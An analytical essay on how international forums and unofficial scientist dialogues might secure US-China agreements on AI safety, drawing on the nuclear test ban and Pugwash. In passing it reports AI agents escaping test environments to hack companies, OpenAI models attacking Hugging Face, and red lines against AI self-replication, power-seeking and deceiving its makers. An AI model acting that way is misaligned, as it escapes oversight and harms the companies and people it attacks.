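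A government that is isolated in an international forum can lose status, meaning its standing in the eyes of others. Inside Story's review of a book by the political scientist Rochelle Terman explains that the stigma of condemnation grows as more countries join in, and that partners can withhold things a government values, such as security cooperation. But the effect of isolation depends on the audience, and a leader whose voters distrust international bodies may welcome being outvoted.

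### Whose requests governments accept

The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, allows researchers to compare requests from friends with requests from rivals. Each government presents its human rights record to the others every few years, and any of them may recommend changes. The government under review must then state publicly which recommendations it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations to see whether it mattered who made them.

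Governments accepted 96 percent of recommendations that praised them or asked for very little, 84 percent of those that asked for something general, and 56 percent of those that demanded a change in behaviour. Terman and Voeten then controlled for the subject of each recommendation, how demanding it was, and lasting differences between countries. A government was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation for each standard deviation closer its voting in the UN General Assembly was to the critic's, and 5 points more likely if the critic sold it weapons. Among the most demanding recommendations, these figures rose to 8 and 6 points. Formal alliances made little difference after controlling for voting, and the results for foreign aid were inconsistent.

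Terman and Voeten argue that governments take criticism from friends more seriously in the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights because a friend who criticises puts a valuable relationship at risk, and so probably means it. A government expects criticism from its enemies and can dismiss it, and accepting it might even look like "kowtowing". Many scholars think such forums work by teaching governments shared standards. Terman and Voeten doubt this, and think a government mainly learns from the review which of its relationships its conduct endangers.

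Governments are also more lenient toward friendly states. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke congratulated it. The governments best placed to persuade a state are therefore often the least willing to ask it to change, although military allies still made 1,454 of the most demanding recommendations.

The study may overstate the influence of friends. A friendly government may know which reforms are already planned and recommend those, and a three-point scale of how demanding requests are would not detect this. Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise. UPR Info, the organisation that collected the data, found that within two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19 percent of the others. Part of this gap presumably arises because governments more readily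 accept recommendations they already intended to carry out.

What a critic asks for also matters much more than who the critic is. Other things equal, states were 28 percentage points less likely to accept a demand for changed behaviour than praise or a minimal request. The right critic can therefore decide a close case, but cannot make a state accept an unwelcome demand.

For AI, this suggests that Brazil or Pakistan might have more success than the United States in asking Beijing to test models before release, and that Britain or Japan might have more success than China in asking Washington to do so. Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming* draws on a wider range of evidence, including survey experiments, and similarly finds that condemnation by adversaries is often counterproductive.

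### China and the nuclear test ban

Human rights recommendations rarely affect a country's military strength, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 did. China signed it even though the terms seemed to favour its rivals. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a permanent ban would preserve a large American advantage in knowledge about warheads.

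In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asks why governments sometimes cooperate on security when doing so does not serve their material power. He studies China between 1980 and 2000, and the test ban is one of his main cases. He considers three processes. A newcomer to an institution may copy the other members, which he calls mimicking, or conform to win approval or avoid shame, which he calls social influence. Persuasion may also change its officials' beliefs. On his account, China accepted the test ban mainly because of social influence, and other countries did not have to bribe or threaten it. Chinese leaders wanted other countries to see China as a responsible major power, and by 1996 they risked being blamed for wrecking a treaty that most of the world wanted.

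Some Chinese explanations support him. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, the summary of a Stanford University report that stays close to Beijing's official view, attributes China's signature partly to a desire to meet "the trend of the modern world". But a Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States had put great pressure on China, so the pressure did not come only from the wider world.

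The rival explanation is that China had finished the tests it needed. It promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty by 1996, then kept testing about twice a year despite international condemnation, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Nuclear Update 1999* (1999). It exploded its last declared device on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty in September. The CISAC summary itself says that China had by then established an effective nuclear force. Arnett, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds that modernising delivery systems, such as missiles, had become more important than modernising warheads. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) mentions two other theories from the time, that China was responding to Japanese aid cuts or that it expected a technical breakthrough that would make tests unnecessary.

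The timing favours the explanation that China stopped nuclear testing because it had finished its tests. If isolation alone had driven Chinese policy, China should have stopped in 1994 or 1995, when the condemnation was already loud. But a country that has finished testing can stop without signing a permanent ban that would constrain it if its needs changed. Finishing the tests explains why China had little to lose by signing, and concern for status helps explain why it signed at all.

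A hypothetical example shows how both explanations can be true. Suppose that, leaving aside what China gained from other countries' restraint, signing would have meant a loss of 8 units in 1994, when it still wanted to test, and 2 units in late 1996. If China would have lost 4 units of standing by refusing in either year, it would have refused in 1994 and signed in 1996. Without the pressure, it would not have signed in either year.

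China also gave ground on inspections. It opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to justify an on-site inspection, because the United States and Russia had much better means of gathering it, according to the Indian Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026). It also wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 members, but the final text requires 30. This modestly supports Johnston's argument, because finishing its tests gave China no reason to accept inspection rules it disliked.

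China's signature has constrained it less than the treaty's text suggests. The treaty is still not in force because eight key states, including China and the United States, have not ratified it, as Kimball (2018) explains in *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry Into Force*. So no inspector has ever used those rules in China. American officials have also accused China of testing in secret, a claim discussed in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*.

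Isolation can fail completely, as it did with India. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3 over Indian objections, as The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* recounts, but India still refused to sign and tested nuclear weapons less than two years later. India had not finished its tests in 1996, so signing would have been a much greater sacrifice for India than it was for China.

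In *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of Johnston's book, Olson (2012) points to China's refusal to join the Ottawa Treaty banning landmines, which may count against the theory. Olson also notes that Johnston relied largely on anonymous interviews about a very secretive subject. One possible reason China signed the test ban but not the landmine treaty is that refusing is easier when other great powers also refuse. The United States and Russia stayed out of the landmine treaty, whereas all four of the other recognised nuclear powers signed the test ban.

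### Who refused what at the AI summits

The United States and China have each declined AI texts that the other accepted. REAIM, in the table below, is a series of conferences on responsible AI in the military.

| Forum | What the text did | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Called for responsible military use of AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Recognised serious risks from advanced AI | Signed | Signed |
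| Seoul, May 2024 | Promised work on shared thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Set out more detailed principles, including on nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris, February 2025 | Supported inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Listed principles on responsibility and chains of command | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
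| New Delhi, February 2026 | Described voluntary initiatives | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the EU agreed in a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The American and Chinese governments both publicly acknowledged this concern, but the declaration did not require either to do anything specific. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test models before release.

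Ministers at the Seoul summit six months later made a more specific promise, to work out when a model's risks would become severe enough to need special measures. China sent a representative but did not sign. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in a separate set of voluntary safety commitments, which suggests that a company can sometimes accept a text that its government will not.

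China said little about why it stayed out of the two Seoul texts, but its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 sets out its general position. It called for rules made through the United Nations, with an equal voice for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' technology. A process led by Britain and South Korea, both American allies, does not fit that position well. This objection may be sincere, convenient, or both.

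The United States has explained its refusals more fully. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Britain also declined to sign the summit's statement, but said the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The American position changed with the presidency. In March 2024, under Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed by consensus with Chinese support. That July it supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI, calling the panel an overreach. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2.

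Later that month in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States still signed the summit's declaration, as did China and more than 80 other countries. It could do so without changing its policy or its public position because the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

The military conferences followed a similar course. Around 60 countries, including both rivals, endorsed the general call in The Hague. The text at A Coruña was somewhat more demanding, with provisions such as clear chains of command over AI weapons, and only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. The Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while an adversary does not.

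### Refusing in public what one accepts in private

The usual argument for forums is that a government finds it easier to join a group than to give way to a rival. Two episodes suggest that giving way to a rival can sometimes be easier.

In September 2024, China declined to endorse a text at the Seoul military conference that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In November, Xi accepted much the same principle from Biden in Lima. The Seoul text was much longer, and China may have objected to other parts of it. But Xi also had reasons to prefer Lima, where he was agreeing to one sentence as the American president's equal. In Seoul, China would have been one of some 60 governments endorsing a document that American allies had drafted.

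Trump provided the second example on 19 November 2026. He told leaders at the APEC summit of Pacific economies that AI was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of it and would not allow any (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). A day earlier, Xi had urged the same economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). Yet Trump met Xi on the day of his speech and, by Bessent's account, the two agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

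Trump therefore seems to object at least partly to the kind of body making the rules. Given what he has told his voters, he would lose face by accepting a global text even if its contents were mild, whereas he can present an understanding with Xi as a deal between two strong leaders. For this American government, a forum may raise F, and being outvoted there may help Trump at home more than it hurts him abroad.

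### The Security Council and the demand for access

The Security Council can bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. According to Roytburg, Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Amodei proposed a series of agreements that would start small.

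American companies publicly asked for international rules a day after their president had rejected them at the General Assembly, which weakened the argument that such rules would be a foreign imposition on American industry. But it is hard to see any effect on policy. Bessent had proposed an incident channel to China before the briefing. Roytburg noted that Xi's remark at the White House about keeping AI under human control closely echoed the speeches at the Council. But Xi didn't need to borrow the phrase, because he had already called for human control in Shanghai in July, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

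Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but Pakistan also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American chip controls, and possibly of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, gave the Council an example. He said that when OpenAI's models attacked his company in the summer, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using those models to defend the company, so they used an open model from China.

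Poorer countries have reason to worry about losing access to AI technology. A rule that only tested and licensed models may be sold suits large companies that can afford the tests, and a government can describe an export control as a safety measure when it mainly wants to stay ahead. The American chip rule of November 2026 will probably make poorer countries more suspicious, since it generally requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia and Brazil, among others. Washington would need the support of such countries if it wanted to isolate China over AI safety.

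But the conflict between access and safety can also be real. Anyone, including people no government wants to help, can copy an open model and remove its safeguards. A coalition that treats every restriction as discrimination would struggle to agree on any limit, even for models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

### China's own organisation

Indonesia and Brazil had already joined a forum led by China. Xi promoted the idea of a global AI body at the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, which Trump had skipped (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*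 (2026).

The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Arabic news site Arab48 also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian states. No major Western democracy joined. InfoCom reported that at the conference that followed, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, and objected to stretching the idea of national security to cover AI.

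The agreement's published aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but do not mention testing models or reporting accidents. The organisation gives Beijing status while making few awkward requests of it. China can now earn approval by sharing technology, so concern for its image is less likely to push it towards specific limits.

The organisation could still become useful for AI safety. Terman and Voeten's results suggest that Beijing would find requests from its own partners harder to dismiss than those from Washington. Members that rely on Chinese models in their banks and hospitals would have a good reason to ask for safety test results. None is known to have asked, and they may be as gentle with China as most of Tunisia's reviewers were with Tunisia, especially while China is providing the training.

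The United States has its own coalition. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partners, including India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, to protect sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Washington might listen if those partners asked for safety commitments, but they joined to secure technology and supplies. Since both rivals have coalitions, neither is likely to feel very isolated.

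### Broad texts and specific promises

Mantilla's explanation for weak international agreements, in *Deflective Cooperation*, fits much of this record. Drawing on Cold War negotiations over conventional weapons, he argues that governments produce a face-saving compromise when they are under social pressure to create an institution but continue to disagree about whether it is a good idea. The pressure is strong enough that no government wants to be seen blocking an agreement, but too weak to make any of them accept a burdensome one. New Delhi is a good example, and Bletchley may be another.

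No forum has yet obtained a specific, burdensome promise on AI from both the United States and China. Both signed texts that required little of them, but at least one usually stayed out when a text required more. The Paris summit was an exception, because the United States rejected a text that would have changed very little.

The test ban shows that a broad forum can do better, and the landmine treaty suggests one condition for this, which is that each rival expects the other to sign. Suppose each rival would lose 3 units by signing an agreement. By refusing, it would lose 2 units of standing with other countries, or 4 if the other rival signs. If China signs, the United States would lose 4 by refusing and only 3 by signing, so it signs too. If China refuses, the United States would lose only 2 by refusing, so it also refuses. The same is true for China. Both signing and both refusing are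 therefore stable outcomes, and the same international pressure can lead to either one. At A Coruña, both rivals stayed out.

A host government could therefore gain more from sounding out Washington and Beijing in private than from collecting another thirty signatures. If each rival knew that the other would sign, the forum could make it embarrassing for either to pull out. Small states could also choose subjects on which the rivals no longer have much to lose from restraint, as was true of nuclear testing for China by the summer of 1996. In AI, the obvious candidate is human control over nuclear launch. The American and Chinese governments have already accepted it in writing, and a wider text could bring in other nuclear powers. Limits on training the most capable models are much less promising while both rivals still expect to gain from the next model.

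## Unofficial dialogue among scientists and former officials

After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China broke off military talks with the United States. American officials wanted to resume them but could not easily ask what Beijing would accept. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that US officials used unofficial meetings to float ideas about how senior the participants in the talks should be and what they should discuss, and then negotiated through official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks in November 2023.

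Diplomats call such meetings track two dialogue if the participants are scientists, scholars and former officials, and track 1.5 if serving officials join in a private capacity. In Beran's example, the US government already knew what it wanted and used the meetings to carry messages. Supporters of track two often make the bolder claim that experts can change what governments want.

For that to happen, the participants must first agree about some danger. If each side learns that the other's accidents could hurt it too, this can raise B, the value of the rival's restraint in the acceptance condition. But people who accept invitations to discuss AI risks are usually worried already, so their agreement may be weak evidence of what their colleagues at home think.

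The participants then need to turn their shared worry into terms that a government could adopt. An official could put "a human must decide whether to launch" into a communiqué, but could do very little with "AI should be safe." Drafting fails when the participants settle on words that each government reads differently.

The participants must also get the terms to officials, which fails if they have no access or if officials think the other side has charmed the participants. Finally, leaders have to want an agreement while the idea is still available. They may never want one, or they may instead use a text that their own diplomats wrote.

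Suppose the chances of getting through these four steps are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Multiplying them gives about 0.05, so even a fairly well-run dialogue would change policy only about one time in twenty. If leaders are already looking for a deal and the last figure rises to 0.9, the overall chance triples to about 0.15. The numbers are invented, but they show why a good dialogue can go on for years without result.

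### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

Twenty-two scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Their meeting grew into a regular series of conferences where American and Soviet scientists could talk. In the 1960s, a smaller Soviet-American study group developed alongside the conferences. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side.

The best-known claim for these meetings concerns missile defence. Suppose a country thinks it needs 200 warheads to reach their targets in order to deter an attack. If its rival builds a defence that can stop 100, the country can still get 200 through by expanding its arsenal to 300. The rival then fears the extra warheads and improves its defence, and both have spent a great deal without becoming safer. A defence could also tempt its owner to strike first, because it would cope much better with the few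 missiles that survived the strike than with a full attack.

Soviet leaders disagreed with this argument at first. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. The Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow. Yet in May 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two defended sites with 100 interceptors each.

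*The Emergence of Cooperation* (Emanuel Adler, 1992) traces the ideas behind the treaty to a group of American strategists and scientists who developed a theory of arms control in the late 1950s. They disagreed on much but agreed enough to argue against people who wanted either disarmament or military superiority. The Kennedy administration adopted their ideas, which then reached the Soviet Union through scientific meetings and official contacts. On this account, the experts had to persuade their own government before they could have much effect on the rival's.

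*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) focuses on the Soviet side of this dialogue. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defences could drive an arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, but some changed their minds over the next few years. The Soviet participants included Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who was senior enough to take an argument to the government.

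Archives confirm that the argument reached the Soviet leadership. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to urge Soviet leaders to accept the American proposal that both countries give up missile defence. He asked for permission to publish an article on the subject, and the authorities refused. His letter shows that a famous scientist could put the right idea to Soviet leaders without persuading them. It isn't evidence that the Pugwash meetings changed anyone's mind, because his secret work kept him away from them. The evidence that Pugwash participants had more success comes largely from their own recollections.

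Soviet leaders also had other reasons to change course. Moscow's missile defence had serious technical problems, and the United States had begun a system of its own, which the Soviet Union could stop only by negotiating. On 27 June 1968, three days after the US Senate voted to keep paying for the American system, the Soviet foreign minister announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits, although he had probably been preparing the decision for longer. The scientists may have contributed most by explaining why an agreement should limit defences as well. Without that explanation, a Soviet government worried about American technology might have tried to limit only offensive missiles.

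In 1962, a proposal from unofficial talks among scientists became an official Soviet offer within three months. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, American and Soviet scientists suggested policing a nuclear test ban with sealed automatic recording stations, which they called black boxes. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory, but the dispute over inspections still helped to prevent a complete ban.

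### Governments that use scientists

Sceptics argue that governments used Pugwash when it suited them and ignored it otherwise, and that the scientists carried messages for leaders who had already made up their minds. The Soviet authorities decided which scientists could travel and expected them to report back. In 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee accused the conferences of serving Soviet propaganda.

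The objection is right about who held the power, but a government can only use an idea that somebody has thought of, and Khrushchev's diplomats had not been offering black boxes before the London meeting. The objection is stronger as a warning about which cases people remember, because Pugwash scientists proposed many things over the years and historians tend to focus on the few that resemble later treaties.

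Evangelista accepts that access to a receptive leader mattered a great deal, and more in Moscow than in Washington because Soviet power was so concentrated. Outsiders had very few ways in, but a leader who liked an idea could adopt it quickly over the objections of the armed forces. American scientists could reach officials, legislators and newspapers fairly easily, but so could their opponents.

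Mikhail Gorbachev was the most receptive of the Soviet leaders. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who met American scientists regularly, advised him directly. Velikhov and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could defeat President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence fairly cheaply, without building one of its own. Gorbachev nevertheless insisted at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that any cuts in nuclear weapons had to come with limits on the American programme. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that this linkage was a mistake. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev recommended dropping it for intermediate-range missiles, and the Politburo agreed the next day. The two countries signed a treaty on those missiles in December.

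The Soviet leadership took years to accept what Sakharov proposed in 1967, but only weeks to accept what he proposed in 1987. His reasoning was not obviously better the second time. Gorbachev wanted an agreement and the talks had stalled, so he was looking for a way to restart them, and he could have found this one without Sakharov.

A frightening event can also make leaders receptive. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that American-Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis, and then two agreements within nine months. It adds that China's leaders have never been through a comparable crisis.

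### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The AI meetings that most resemble Pugwash are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories of their statements include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, has also signed.

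| Meeting | What the scientists asked for | Signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most advanced models, independent audits, and a third of AI research budgets for safety | Yao, Bengio |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross | Hinton, Yao, Bengio |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for emergencies, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification | Hinton, Yao, Bengio |
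| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design | Hinton, Yao |

The Beijing statement comes closest to terms that a government could adopt. Under its red lines, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things. The two governments have not jointly adopted any of these five red lines. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, already lists AI agents that escaped their test environments to hack other companies, which comes at least very close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks.

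IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), urged states to prepare together for AI emergencies. Two years later the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel. The agreement is hard to credit to the scientists because the idea was older than their statement. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister already seemed serious about an emergency line for AI when they met the Americans near San Francisco in November 2023.

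The scientists' statements are public, so anyone can check what they asked for and when. That is an advantage over secret talks, but publishing them also means participants have to agree on every sentence and can't easily explore concessions their governments might dislike.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

A much more private dialogue began in October 2019 between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Brookings had proposed it that summer to the centre's head, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The two teams had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). Two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the dialogue.

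Participants described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, thinks the memos were among its most useful products. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead has a reason to cut corners on safety itself. A competent memo from the rival weakens that reason, which raises p in the acceptance condition.

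The teams also worked through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the American scenarios, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side tended to write scenarios about what frightened it most.

The first six entries in their glossary of AI terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Unusually, the teams mostly compared the two governments' published definitions instead of trying to write shared ones. This produces no commitment, but it can stop two officials from signing the same phrase while meaning different things.

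The first official AI talks went badly, even though experts had been discussing AI dangers in private for more than four years. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar in the dialogue, called the talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Either the experts' shared understanding had not reached the Chinese negotiators, or it had, but the negotiators had been instructed to talk about chips.

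### Other dialogues in 2025 and 2026

Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts 12 track two dialogues on AI between China and the West. The National Committee on US-China Relations runs dialogues on several subjects, and an economics dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies includes AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes track two meetings, according to the author note to Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told KPBS that she had joined substantive discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, and that people spoke more candidly because they did not have to produce a public consensus.

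Track 1.5 talks have also continued. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) describes an August 2026 meeting hosted by the Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. The roughly 40 attendees included Chinese officials and American business figures, though the published theme was general China-US relations rather than AI.

The same two leaders decide whether to use any of the twelve dialogues, so the dialogues' chances of success are not independent. With the invented figures given earlier, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 46 percent if they were independent, but only about 27 percent if they all depend on the same leaders wanting a deal.

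An AI model, rather than a meeting, seems to have made American leaders more interested in AI talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities. Some track two participants told KPBS that the Trump administration nonetheless paid less attention to their meetings than its predecessors had.

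### Did track two prepare the Lima statement?

Supporters of track two talks on AI claim as their main success the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima in November 2024. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that it "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the track two level. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings laid the groundwork, but gives no evidence for this. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who led the American team, said only that the teams had agreed on the principle and were proud that the presidents later endorsed it.

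Andrew Forrest, the founder of the Minderoo Foundation, credited the glossary for the sentence agreed in Lima. That is hard to believe, because the teams published the glossary in August 2024, three months before the Lima meeting, and Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate.

All of these people helped to run, fund or staff the dialogues they were praising, but one piece of evidence doesn't depend on their memories. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams thought humans must "maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons". This shows that well-connected Chinese experts had accepted the principle before their government did so in public, and the wording is quite close to the Lima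 text.

But the United States, Britain and France had already promised at a UN conference in August 2022 to maintain human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, so American diplomats did not need Brookings for the wording. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar promise, as The Japan Times (2024) reported.

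The Lima sentence covers only the nuclear decision itself, as the April 2024 Brookings text does, whereas the 2022 promise also covered the steps that inform the decision, such as the analysis of warning data. The unofficial talks may have shown the Americans which narrower version China could accept. It is just as possible that Chinese diplomats insisted on the narrower version without reading anything from Brookings, because negotiators usually narrow a promise when the other side hesitates.

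Sullivan does not credit unofficial talks with producing the sentence. He calls them valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. He says China was wary partly because Russia had opposed similar language, and an agreement with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan has a reason to emphasise official diplomacy, since he was in charge of it, but he identifies an obstacle that a meeting of scholars could hardly remove.

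Shanahan's phrase "only possible" is therefore too strong. The track two talks probably made the American request less surprising to China and gave Washington some reason to think the request was worth pursuing, but no public evidence shows that the talks changed Xi's decision.

### Criticisms of the AI dialogues

Chinese participants may not be independent. Some are former officials and many work at state universities, and a scholar who openly contradicted Beijing on nuclear policy could expect trouble. Americans may therefore hear the official position from people who appear to be speaking for themselves. The usual reply is that wholly independent participants would achieve little, because nobody in the Chinese government would listen to them. Millionshchikov, for example, was worth persuading because he was close to the Soviet state.

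Unofficial dialogue is better for passing on ideas than for forming a shared view. If a Chinese expert says he fears losing control of AI, an American can't be sure whether he believes it, has permission to say it, or both. Permission would still be informative, since it would suggest that Beijing is at least willing to try out the position. Chinese participants also sometimes disagree with each other. At the 2025 Brookings event, Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would ever produce AI as capable as a human across most tasks, while Xiao Qian said that some Chinese scientists strongly believed the field was heading there.

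The same people also tend to meet repeatedly. Brookings sees this as a strength because trust takes time, and friendships made in person before the pandemic helped the teams continue online. Hass says that several rounds could pass without progress before a sudden advance. But participants can get better at agreeing with each other than at predicting what governments will do, and Kimmel found some sign of this. He asked former American officials who had negotiated with China, and a separate group working on AI safety in track two dialogues, to rate the chance of productive official talks on twelve topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly all twelve.

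The track two group may know something about Chinese thinking on AI that the former officials, after bad experiences in earlier negotiations, have missed. But it may equally have met the Chinese experts who are most worried about AI and mistaken them for the people who write negotiators' instructions. Inviting a few sceptical officials to each round, even just to observe, would help show which is true.

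The absence of companies is a more serious gap, because they build the models and know the most about them. Pugwash could draw on physicists who had designed nuclear weapons, whereas a think tank fellow may never have seen an unreleased AI model. Soon after the Geneva talks, Xu and Sun (2024) called for more involvement by people outside government. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask companies and researchers for public comments before it negotiates, as it did for the Board of Trade with China.

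Organisers have some reason to be cautious about inviting companies. An engineer from a leading laboratory might reveal a trade secret or break an export rule, and an executive might steer the discussion towards limits that hurt competitors. Organisers should therefore choose the subject carefully, but they should still include the people who would have to carry out most of the promises.

### Evidence that would show influence

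R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another participant in the Brookings dialogue, says track two is useful partly because governments can deny any connection with its results. That deniability also makes its influence hard to measure, because officials have a strong incentive to present ideas from private meetings as their government's own, and participants have a strong incentive to claim credit for them.

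Draft wording from a dialogue that later appears in an official text would be good evidence of the dialogue's influence, provided no government had used the wording earlier. The black boxes of 1962 nearly meet this test, but the Lima sentence does not. Stronger evidence would be a memo from the time that shows an official citing a track two paper while deciding what to offer, or testimony from a Chinese negotiator who took no part in the dialogues. Organisers could help historians by depositing dated drafts in a closed archive and releasing them after ten or fifteen years.

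Assessments of unofficial dialogue should also count its failures. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reviews a track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons between the United States and China that ran for about fifteen years, until 2019, without leading to the regular official nuclear talks that Washington wanted. Supporters of track two mention this dialogue much less often than Lima.

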